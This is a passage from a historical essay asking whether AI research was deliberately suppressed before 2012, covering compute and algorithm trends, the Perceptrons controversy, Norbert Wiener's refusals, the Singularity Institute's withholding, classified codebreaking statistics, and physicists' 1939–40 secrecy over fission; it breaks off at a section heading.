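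Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump in training compute in 2012, and their results barely change if the faster trend starts then instead of in 2010. This fits a gradual change in habits better than the release of a secret. Suppression is still possible, because training compute depends on what people choose to spend as well as on what chips can do. Perhaps researchers spent little before 2010 because nobody had told them that spending more would improve results, but that would be suppression only if somebody already knew it would.

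### Weak on small machines

It would have been difficult to know. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which improvements made training language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms at about 22,000 times. They measured each improvement by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). When *f* is constant, the new method helps everyone equally. When *f* grows with *C*, people with large computers benefit a lot, while people with small ones see little benefit.

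Most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested were small and roughly constant. The big exception was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the computing budgets typical in 2017, it would have needed about 77 times as much. A second improvement, a better rule for balancing the size of a network against the amount of text it learns from, also helps mainly at large scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct.

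Together, the improvements are worth a factor of about 3,360 at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, but perhaps only 20 at 10¹⁶. Even 10¹⁶ is about fifty times the level at which Sevilla and colleagues' older trend ended. A researcher who discovered the Transformer in 2005 and tried it on an ordinary computer might well have dismissed it as a modest improvement. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing today make good ideas harder to discover as well as to use, and that some methods might look worse than their rivals on small machines but better on large ones.

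The largest numbers are extrapolations, because the networks they trained had at most 29 million weights. They also admit that more careful tuning might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. The experiments concerned progress in language modelling after 2012, whereas AlexNet's methods were older and for vision. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the pattern but suggests another reason for it, that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, researchers with slower computers might have found better methods for those computers. We therefore can't say that small machines rule out powerful methods in general, only that the methods that took over after 2012 depended on scale.

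Neural networks looked weak in the 1980s. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) discusses a network from that period, which he calls Exor, that learned to tell whether two inputs, each zero or one, were different. It took 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle to learn a rule that a programmer could have written in one line. Papert warned that neural networks "scale very badly" and that nobody had shown they would keep working on problems of realistic size. He turned out to be wrong, but this was a reasonable reading of the results he had.

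A serious problem for the suppression claim is that it requires the people who found a powerful method to have seen its danger. On the machines of the time, these methods could read handwritten digits and solve toy problems, and nobody had much reason to think them dangerous. A far-sighted person might have argued that they would become dangerous on the computers of 2012, but that person would have been trying to suppress methods that were already in university libraries.

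### Suppression by scepticism

People did hold neural networks back, by arguing that they were a waste of time and money. The best-known case is the dispute over *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Minsky and Papert. Its most famous example is the exclusive-or (XOR) task, which a short proof shows a single-layer perceptron cannot do. Suppose a unit with two inputs fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. It must stay off when both inputs are zero, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is one, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are one, although XOR requires it to stay off.

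A network with a middle layer can do the task. Minsky and Papert knew that adding layers might help, but they offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Many readers treated that guess as part of the proof. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examines how the official history came to be that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. He argues that this reading prevailed because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was establishing itself at the time. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as explicit rules, had its own funding and authorities and needed to justify its position. In his view the evidence left room for other readings, as the revival of neural networks in the 1980s showed.

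Papert's account supports part of this. He admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky were annoyed to see money and effort going into what they considered misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use. He also complains that people misread the book, more than half of which, he says, is about surprising things that perceptrons can do. We should be careful with that complaint, because he was defending his reputation. His admission of hostility, which is what matters here, is easier to believe because it made him look worse. He and Minsky thought that perceptrons were getting too much attention for what they could do, which is close to the opposite of the motive the suppression claim requires.

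Olazaran's sociological approach probably understates how much the technical facts mattered. He treats technical superiority as something a debate produces, so he doesn't accept it as an explanation of who won. But in 1969 nobody had a working method for training the middle layers, and computers could not have done much with one. Minsky and Papert's pessimism lasted partly because it fit the available evidence for a long time.

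Interest in neural networks revived after 1986 and then faded again, and Hinton later conceded that he and his colleagues had oversold their work. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton write that most vision and machine learning researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks before the 2012 contest. Some of the resistance came through peer review. In his 2019 Turing Award lecture, Hinton recalled that a leading conference rejected a deep learning paper in 2007 because it had already accepted one on the subject. He also recalled that in 2009 a reviewer told Bengio that neural networks had no place at another conference. In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper on scene labelling from the main computer vision conference and told the organisers that the reviewers were clueless, biased or both.

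These stories come from researchers whose approach later succeeded, and most researchers have stories about obtuse reviewers. The vision conference rejects about three-quarters of what it receives. Still, a field that had largely abandoned an approach probably didn't judge papers about it neutrally. But rejection did not keep the work secret. LeCun's paper appeared at a machine learning conference a few months later, and anyone could read it. Within about three years of AlexNet, vision researchers found it hard to publish without comparing their methods to a convolutional network.

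### Hardware, data, ideas and fashion

Hooker attributes the long delay to what she calls the hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor is bad at this because it has to fetch numbers from memory through a single narrow channel, so it often sits idle. In the late 1980s and the 1990s several groups built special machines for AI, but most suited the rule-based programs then in fashion, and the few designed for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a mass market. Graphics processors avoided this problem because gamers paid for their development. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year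 later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

The available software also held back neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned Lisp or Prolog, which are good for logical rules but clumsy for neural networks. Convenient tools for neural networks only started to appear in the 1990s and early 2000s.

LeCun's group trained networks with several layers on ordinary processors in 1989, and by 1996 its networks were reading cheques commercially, so Hooker goes too far when she writes that such training "simply wasn't possible". Training large networks was impractical. She also acknowledges a deeper difficulty, that nobody can rerun history with different chips to see which ideas would have won. Hardware isn't purely a matter of luck either. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence what chip makers build,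 and a field that believed in neural networks might have pressed harder for suitable machines.

Papert's view of the 1980s revival counts against the hardware explanation. He thought the revival was cultural, since its demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was probably right about the demonstrations. Neglect explains why backpropagation became popular in 1986 rather than 1974, and faster computers don't. But computers mattered enormously for building a program that beat every rival at recognising photographs, which was much harder than producing a demonstration that impressed psychologists.

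The closest thing to a clean test of hardware against algorithms came in 2010. Cireșan and his colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory trained an old-fashioned network without convolutions, using ordinary backpropagation on a graphics processor, and set a record for recognising handwritten digits. They also relied on distorting the training images, a technique dating from 1990. Schmidhuber concludes from this in his critique that better use of hardware had mattered more than better algorithms. The result comes from his own group and covers only one fairly easy task, but unlike AlexNet, which changed several things at once, it separates the two causes.

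On this evidence, compute explains more of the delay than anything else. Data comes next, because a network with 60 million weights would have been little use with the tens of thousands of labelled pictures available before ImageNet. Algorithms also helped, but less. Rectified linear units sped up training several times over, and Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, meaning that it learned its training pictures too closely to do well on new ones. These are large gains for single ideas, but small compared with a factor of 2,500 in compute.

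The effect of fashion is harder to measure, but the dates limit how much it could have delayed AlexNet itself. ImageNet came out in 2009 and Nair and Hinton's paper on rectified linear units in 2010. The graphics card that Krizhevsky used went on sale in November 2010, and he won the contest less than two years later. Any larger effect of fashion must therefore have come earlier and less directly. If more people had believed in neural networks in the 1990s, somebody might have started collecting a million labelled photographs sooner, or moved the calculations onto graphics processors before 2004. That could have saved several years, but not the whole gap between 1989 and 2012, because affordable chips that were fast enough did not exist for most of that time.

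## Was AI work held back before 2012, and for what reasons?

None of AlexNet's ingredients had been secret, but people did hold back other work related to AI before 2012. Some did so out of conscience, governments and companies did so for other reasons, and a few manuscripts went unpublished because nobody wanted them. The cases that matter most for the suppression claim are those in which a researcher had a working method, thought it was dangerous and kept it from everyone else.

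### Norbert Wiener's refusals

The best candidate for a researcher who held work back because of its dangers is Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its central ideas is feedback, in which a machine measures the results of its actions and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. After the Second World War, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a wartime paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused and published his reply in *The Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act, and said he did not expect to publish any future work that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

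Wiener clearly stated the motive that the suppression claim requires. But he admitted in the same letter that the man could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and that he was protesting only "pro forma". He didn't favour secrecy in general, and thought that the wartime restrictions on talk between scientists would eventually kill science if they continued in peacetime.

Wiener did not name the paper, but it was probably his February 1942 report on predicting the path of an aircraft. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), that report was openly published in 1949. If it was the same paper, Wiener put his name to a public edition about two years after refusing to send a copy.

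By 1948, Wiener had concluded that suppression was hopeless. He wrote that "We do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments" in a passage of his book *Cybernetics*, which a website later reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). He argued that the techniques "belong to the age", so if careful people kept quiet, the least responsible engineers would develop the subject instead. He thought it better to explain the work to the public and to stick to fields such as physiology, which were far from war and exploitation.

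In 1949 Wiener turned down a large industrial company, General Electric by later accounts, that wanted his advice on automatic control. He explained why in a letter to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He guessed that factories without employees would cause a crisis within ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two if a war sped up their development. He was equally willing to support the union in suppressing the ideas completely or to help it build the machines and keep the profits for workers.

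In the same letter, Wiener described the method he would have given the company. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments, then turn shafts and move other equipment, while sensors reported the results back to it. He thought this was so obvious that other people would soon suggest it, and warned Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air". So he refused to work as a consultant but still shared the technique. Time's *Come the Revolution* reports that around 1950 he even described the tools of automatic control at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management in Manhattan, before warning his audience about the consequences of using them too quickly.

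In an account of this period quoted by The New York Review of Books, Wiener said he had decided to give up secrecy and seek "the greatest publicity" for both the promise and the dangers of the new techniques. He kept to that decision in a later preface to *Cybernetics*, where he judged that the social dangers he had warned about were now plainly visible but still urged researchers in the field to take up the ideas of the previous decade. The new edition included a chapter on machines that learn.

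Wiener may have left some dangerous ideas unwritten, and nobody can list them. But the historian Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), writes that Wiener kept talking to colleagues about his ideas. Heims adds that most of them were offended or embarrassed by his refusal to do military work and considered him an eccentric at best. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and contrasted it with the complacency of most scientists. Both accounts are evidence against a shared norm of withholding, although both writers admired Wiener and had some reason to make him look exceptional.

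Wiener's private quarrel with other researchers may have held AI back more than his moral scruples did. In 1951 he abruptly broke with Warren McCulloch and a group of younger researchers at MIT. They had planned to study together how feedback and nerve cells interact. McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had published the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943. The New York Review of Books attributes the break to a false story that Wiener's wife told him about the group, but cautions that the evidence comes from a single informant who spoke ten years later. Pitts took the break very badly and reportedly burned his unfinished thesis on three-dimensional neural networks before anyone could read it, apparently out of despair.

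### Calls for others to stop

Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT professor, went further than Wiener by arguing that some research should not be done at all. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how seriously people took it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he objected to two kinds of computer application. He found it obscene to substitute a machine for a person in work that required respect, understanding and love. He also opposed applications with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, unless they met a pressing human need that nothing else could meet.

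Speech recognition was Weizenbaum's example of the latter. The Defense Department was then funding a large research programme on it, and he suspected that the main result would be to make it much easier for governments to listen in on telephone calls. He had no speech recognition method of his own to withhold, and the researchers who did continued their work. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, published a scathing review of the book. The Defense Department's programme ended in 1976, but there is little reason to credit Weizenbaum for that, because it had been planned to last five years and its sponsors were disappointed with the results.

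The best-known appeal of this kind came from Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In a 2000 *Wired* article, he called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up pursuing certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because they were too dangerous. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, which he thought might be enough for intelligent robots. Joy was an expert on operating systems and chip design, and had come to the subject by reading other people's predictions about AI. He wrote that he could imagine one day feeling obliged to stop his own work on software, but that the day had not come yet. His article started a long public argument, which would have worked against any attempt to suppress the research quietly.

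### The Singularity Institute

A stronger case comes from the Singularity Institute. In 2011 Carl Shulman, who worked there, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work that he thought was relevant to building AGI. Shulman was in a position to know, unlike the outsiders who had speculated on LessWrong a year earlier about hidden insights. His remark is good evidence that at least one person held back ideas about AI for safety reasons before 2012. The institute, by then called MIRI, made this its policy in 2018.

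The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 to build advanced AI quickly, and Yudkowsky published his early thoughts on how to do it. He became more cautious as he came to think that such an AI would be disastrous by default. Nobody outside the institute has been able to test the ideas he kept back, so we don't know whether they were any good.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) of the charity evaluator GiveWell tried to judge the institute from its public record. He found that it published little for the size of its staff and seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or theory, such as blog posts and training people to think more rationally. The institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, of which it lost $118,803 to theft. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and broadly agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or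 ones the institute had not clearly answered.

A defender of the suppression claim could fairly reply that a group hiding its best work would also look unproductive. Karnofsky had already proposed a way around this problem in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who supported the institute. According to the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), they disagreed about whether the institute should produce something commercially useful. Karnofsky thought that people with unique insights into AGI ought to be able to make progress in harmless areas, such as speech recognition or translation, without revealing anything dangerous. Tallinn compared the institute's work to the search for a cure for a terminal disease, where nobody would demand a saleable by-product.

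Tallinn's answer reasonably defends the institute's priorities but gives no evidence that the method worked. He vouched for the staff's intelligence and said their most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of friendly AI, though he said he knew only part of their research. Karnofsky saw little technical accomplishment. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that within a few years a company such as Google or Facebook might come up with insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted it, except perhaps for Google.

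Amodei's guess was closer to what happened, so a small charity's silence could have achieved little. Even if Yudkowsky had privately worked out the whole method behind AlexNet, he would have had no influence over the Toronto laboratory that was about to publish it.

### Warnings in print

Other people who saw the danger published both the warning and their ideas. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture that machines would eventually take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, developed the idea in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine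 would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Good thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. His article also described how he would build it, using a large artificial neural network whose units worked in parallel and strengthened their connections through use. He had kept the secrets of wartime codebreaking for two decades, so he knew how to stay silent about something dangerous. But he thought humanity's survival depended on building the machine early, which gave him a reason to publish. He took the danger seriously and still drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky.

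Ben Goertzel served for a time as director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, yet in 2008 he released the code of OpenCog, his attempt at a general AI, for anyone to use. He argued that open development would let many people find mistakes and would prevent a small group from controlling the technology. He also publicly disputed the institute's view that a general AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless somebody had first proved it safe. OpenCog never came close to general intelligence, so we can learn little from its release about the effects of publishing a powerful method, but the release does make it hard to believe that even the institute's own staff observed a rule of silence.

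### Secret work for governments

Governments had much more power than Wiener or Yudkowsky to keep work secret, and some of the work governments classified later became important in AI.

| Work | Who kept it secret | First written or used | First open account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's theory of prediction | American wartime research office | 1942 | 1949, though a Soviet mathematician published part of it in 1941 |
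| Weighing evidence by adding scores | British codebreakers | About 1941 | 1950 |
| Estimating the chance of something never seen before | British codebreakers | About 1941 | 1953 |
| Hidden Markov models | Institute for Defense Analyses, Princeton | Early 1960s | 1966 |
| Searching telephone calls by their content | US National Security Agency (NSA) | About 2004 | 2015, from leaked documents |

Wiener's report came out of work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes several seconds to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim at the place where the aircraft will be. Wiener's approach was to predict the next position from a weighted sum of past radar readings. In a simplified version, with readings at regular intervals and no noise, the predicted value *h* steps ahead is Σₖ wₖx(t−k), where x(t−k) is the reading from *k* steps ago. The best weights are the ones that make the average squared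 error as small as possible, and they satisfy one equation for each past reading *j*:

Σₖ wₖR(j−k) = R(j+h)

Here R(m) is the average product of two readings taken *m* steps apart, which engineers can measure from earlier flights. If readings a few steps apart are closely related, past readings predict future ones well, and the equations give the weight for each reading.

According to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*, officials promptly classified the report, and its yellow covers and difficult mathematics earned it the nickname "Yellow Peril". The gun-aiming device that Wiener built with the engineer Julian Bigelow never saw combat, because the Army chose a simpler Bell Laboratories design that would be ready sooner. Yet the project had a long influence. Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) describes how Wiener came to treat the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot,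 then of the Allied gunner, and eventually of the human mind. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff published a learning rule for simple neural networks that uses many small corrections to reach roughly the same weights as solving the equations would.

Secrecy could have delayed that line of research by seven years at most. The delay was probably shorter, since Andrei Kolmogorov had published the theory for regularly spaced readings in a Soviet journal in 1941, and Wiener was free to discuss feedback after the war.

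The British codebreakers' secrets lasted longer. Turing needed a way to combine many weak clues about the settings of the German Enigma cipher machine, so he scored each clue by how much more likely it was if a guess was right than if it was wrong:

score = 10 × log₁₀ [P(clue if right) ÷ P(clue if wrong)]

A clue that is twice as likely if the guess is right as if it is wrong scores about 3. Scores from independent clues add up, so ten such clues score about 30, which multiplies the odds in favour of the guess by about a thousand. British intelligence withheld Turing's papers on the subject until 2012, some seventy years after he wrote them. But Good set out the method in a book in 1950 without mentioning codebreaking, so statisticians could use it long before its origin became public.

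In 1953 Good also published another of Turing's wartime ideas and credited him. The idea was that the chance of the next item in a sample being new is roughly the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If 50 words appear just once in a text of 1,000 words, there is about a 5% chance that the next word will be new. This later became useful in speech recognition, where word sequences missing from the training data come up constantly. The secrecy lasted about twelve years and ended decades before computers were good enough for speech researchers to want the formula.

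Hidden Markov models had a greater effect on AI. These are the "older statistical methods" that powered the best telephone speech recognition systems until about 2011. Such a model assumes that a sequence of hidden states, for example the sounds a speaker intends, produced the recording we can observe. It assigns each combination of states *s* and observations *o* the probability:

P(s, o) = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(oₜ | sₜ)

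In a hidden Markov model of speech, each state depends only on the one before it, and each short piece of audio depends only on the current state. Leonard Baum, Lloyd Welch and their colleagues found a way to learn the model's probabilities without anyone labelling the hidden states. The program starts with a guess at the probabilities, works out how likely each state was at each moment, updates the probabilities to match, and repeats.

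Hidden Markov models, one of the most successful methods in open AI research, came out of secret work. Baum and Welch worked on them at a branch of the Institute for Defense Analyses that did codebreaking research for the NSA. They were allowed to publish the mathematics from 1966, but not to say how the agency used it, and a 1967 paper by Baum applied it to ecology instead. James Baker reportedly learned about the models from a summer job at the institute. In the 1970s he applied them to speech at Carnegie Mellon University, while researchers at IBM did similar work.

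Weizenbaum's worry about telephone surveillance was well founded. In 2015 The Intercept reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described systems that turned intercepted calls into rough text so that analysts could search for keywords. The NSA had been running such systems since about 2004. It had an enormous quantity of recordings, and even bad transcripts were useful because a search can succeed when the program gets many words wrong. NSA staff had no obvious reason to understate their abilities in internal documents, so if the agency had secretly had neural networks as good as those of 2015, we would expect the documents from the 2000s to describe something better than rough text.

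Government researchers can be ahead of everyone else, as British cryptographers were with public-key cryptography. But in the known AI-related cases, the new mathematics was all statistical, and it appeared in public within about twelve years. Other projects may still be classified. The CIA's perceptron trials stayed secret for more than half a century, though they used a published method and failed.

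Since the 1990s, export controls have covered some neural network hardware, but they left scientists free to publish training methods. The United States and its allies require a licence to export "neural computers", meaning devices whose hardware can change the strength and number of connections between many simple components. The rule exempts basic research and anything already in the public domain. AlexNet ran on ordinary graphics cards rather than neural computers. The listing shows that officials thought neural hardware might have military value, but few people built any, mainly because it was expensive.

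### Money and neglect

Commercial secrecy probably slowed at least one branch of AI. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer led a group at IBM that taught computers to translate using statistics from translated texts, mostly records of the Canadian parliament in English and French. In 1993 they left for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund known for its secrecy about how it predicts prices, and several colleagues followed. Brown had been one of Hinton's doctoral students, and Baum had earlier helped the fund's founder, Jim Simons, get started in trading. The fund employed a good share of the world's experts in learning from sequences, and its profits suggest that they found useful methods.

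IBM's translation team published a full mathematical account of its work in the year that Brown and Mercer left, but other researchers lacked the team's software and people. In 1999 a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University rebuilt the IBM programs from the published description and released them for free, after which statistical translation spread quickly. The departures probably caused some of the six-year delay, although slow computers and a shortage of translated text contributed too. The researchers left for higher pay, and others could reconstruct most of what they took with them.

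Companies also restrict methods with patents, but a patent requires its owner to describe the method publicly. AT&T patented LeCun's convolutional networks around 1990, and the patents passed to NCR, a maker of bank machines, when AT&T split up in the mid-1990s. LeCun has recalled that nobody at NCR seemed to understand what the patents covered. They expired in 2007 without having stopped others from using the idea.

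At least one early report on neural networks went unpublished for twenty years because of neglect. In 1948 Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery* for his employer, Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He described networks of simple units connected at random, each of which took two inputs and switched off only when both were on. A teacher could train the network by changing its connections to strengthen useful behaviour and cut off the rest. The laboratory's director dismissed the report as a schoolboy essay, and it wasn't published until 1968.

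Turing's work on neural networks went unpublished for twenty years, but not because he was trying to protect the world from it. He wanted to continue the work and hoped to simulate his networks on a computer. The delay probably did little harm to the field, since McCulloch and Pitts had already published their model, other researchers were simulating trainable networks by 1954, and Rosenblatt described the perceptron in 1958. Turing had also published his more general ideas about teaching machines in a 1950 paper.

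Something similar happened to Wiener on a smaller scale. In 1949 *The New York Times* invited him to write about the coming machine age, and an editor asked for a new draft. He wrote one, but the newspaper somehow never printed it. A scholar found the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012, as dusan (2013) recounts in *Norbert Wiener*, a post on the archive site Monoskop. An editorial mix-up had kept a warning about intelligent machines out of print for more than sixty years, even though Wiener was trying hard to publicise the subject when he wrote it.

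### What leading researchers believed

All these cases involve individuals or single institutions. Many researchers would have kept quiet independently only if they had each thought their methods were dangerous. There is direct evidence of what researchers thought about this just before the field sped up.

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which Horvitz chose because biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. In its summary that August, the panel said its members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described, and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. But they wanted more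 research on how to predict and check the behaviour of complicated programs. They also took nearer-term problems seriously, including criminals' use of AI and the loss of privacy.

The AAAI panel was a small group chosen by one person, and someone who was hiding a dangerous method might have kept quiet at Asilomar too. But the panel's view was common. When organisers polled the audience at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% expected computers to need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. People with such expectations might still have worried about surveillance or weapons, as Weizenbaum and Wiener did, but they had little reason to think a better learning algorithm was too dangerous to publish. The AAAI panel recommended that researchers explain to the public why most of them felt comfortable about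 the more extreme risks.

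## How did physics and cryptography keep results secret, and for how long?

In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing powerful results that they judged dangerous, which is roughly what AI researchers did according to the suppression claim. British and American cryptographers also kept important discoveries secret in the 1970s, mainly because intelligence agencies wanted them to. These secrets have since come out, so we can check how long each one lasted before somebody else found the same thing.

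### Szilard's request

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it, a process they named fission. If each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that he had patented the general idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he had also proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists disliked the secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the form he then had in mind.

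The crucial number in 1939 was how many neutrons each fission releases. Call it ν, and call p the fraction of those neutrons that go on to split another nucleus. The reaction keeps itself going only if:

ν × p ≥ 1

Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University estimated that ν was about two. At that value, half of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction, which looked barely possible. The true value is about 2.5, which lowers the requirement to 40%.

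On 2 February 1939, before anyone had measured whether fission releases neutrons, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately, and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. His letter said that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi, who had answered Szilard's first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!", wrote to Joliot without mentioning the idea. No cable came for weeks, and Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the proposal. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

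The Columbia group had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris at the end of March. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, but the journals would delay printing. The submissions would establish who had been first, which protected the credit scientists most feared losing. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and so did a rival group in Washington that had also seen neutrons come out of uranium. Niels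 Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate. The organisers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper before it appeared.

Joliot refused. "Question studied my opinion is to publish now", he cabled on about 6 April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team could hardly believe that everybody would stick to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. They might lose both credit and funding if somebody else published first. They also thought that a bomb, if anyone could build one, would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away. They had wrongly gathered from a news agency's report that the Washington group had already announced their result. Columbia gave up and asked the *Physical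 Review* to print its papers.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of ν, between three and four. The figure was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The estimate alarmed the physicist George Thomson, who warned the British government, and German physicists sent two separate letters to their own authorities.

Weart seems generous in thinking Szilard and his friends very nearly succeeded. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and physicists everywhere knew to look for neutrons next. Only Columbia and Paris were doing this particular experiment in early 1939, so a secrecy pact might have gained some months, but it could hardly have stopped the Germans from repeating the measurement.

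### Silence in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in neutral countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, continued. In less than a year, according to Weart's list of unpublished discoveries, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out that a reactor was possible with the right moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. Secrecy did not prevent these independent discoveries, because all the physicists had started from the same published papers.

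Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay it until further notice. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He suggested that the government pay young physicists extra to make up for the lost publications. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing. An admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists could censor themselves.

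Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the only moderator that seemed feasible to them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia work, then had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep it secret, which he did.

In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft paper on how neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, which he expected to undergo fission too. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard wrote back at once, falsely implying that an official secrecy scheme was already under way, and Turner delayed the paper.

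The next leak came on 15 June, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They reported making neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step of Turner's route. They were interested in elements heavier than uranium and saw no danger because they had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

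The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was setting up a review system through the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him any paper related to fission. His committee passed the papers around by post, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a small circle. He promised authors that the withheld papers would eventually come out with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks America had stopped publishing fission research.

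This prepublication review worked without any law behind it. Weart stresses that physicists ran it with no government participation. However, the Nuclear Museum credits Vannevar Bush, whose new National Defense Research Committee took over the uranium work in June 1940, with blocking further articles on the subject. Both are probably right, since Breit had the editors' cooperation and Bush controlled the funding. The silence was therefore purely voluntary for only a short time before the state backed it, and we can't say how long it would have lasted without that backing. The timing also helped. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told him that he would have opposed such a scheme only six months earlier.

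### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

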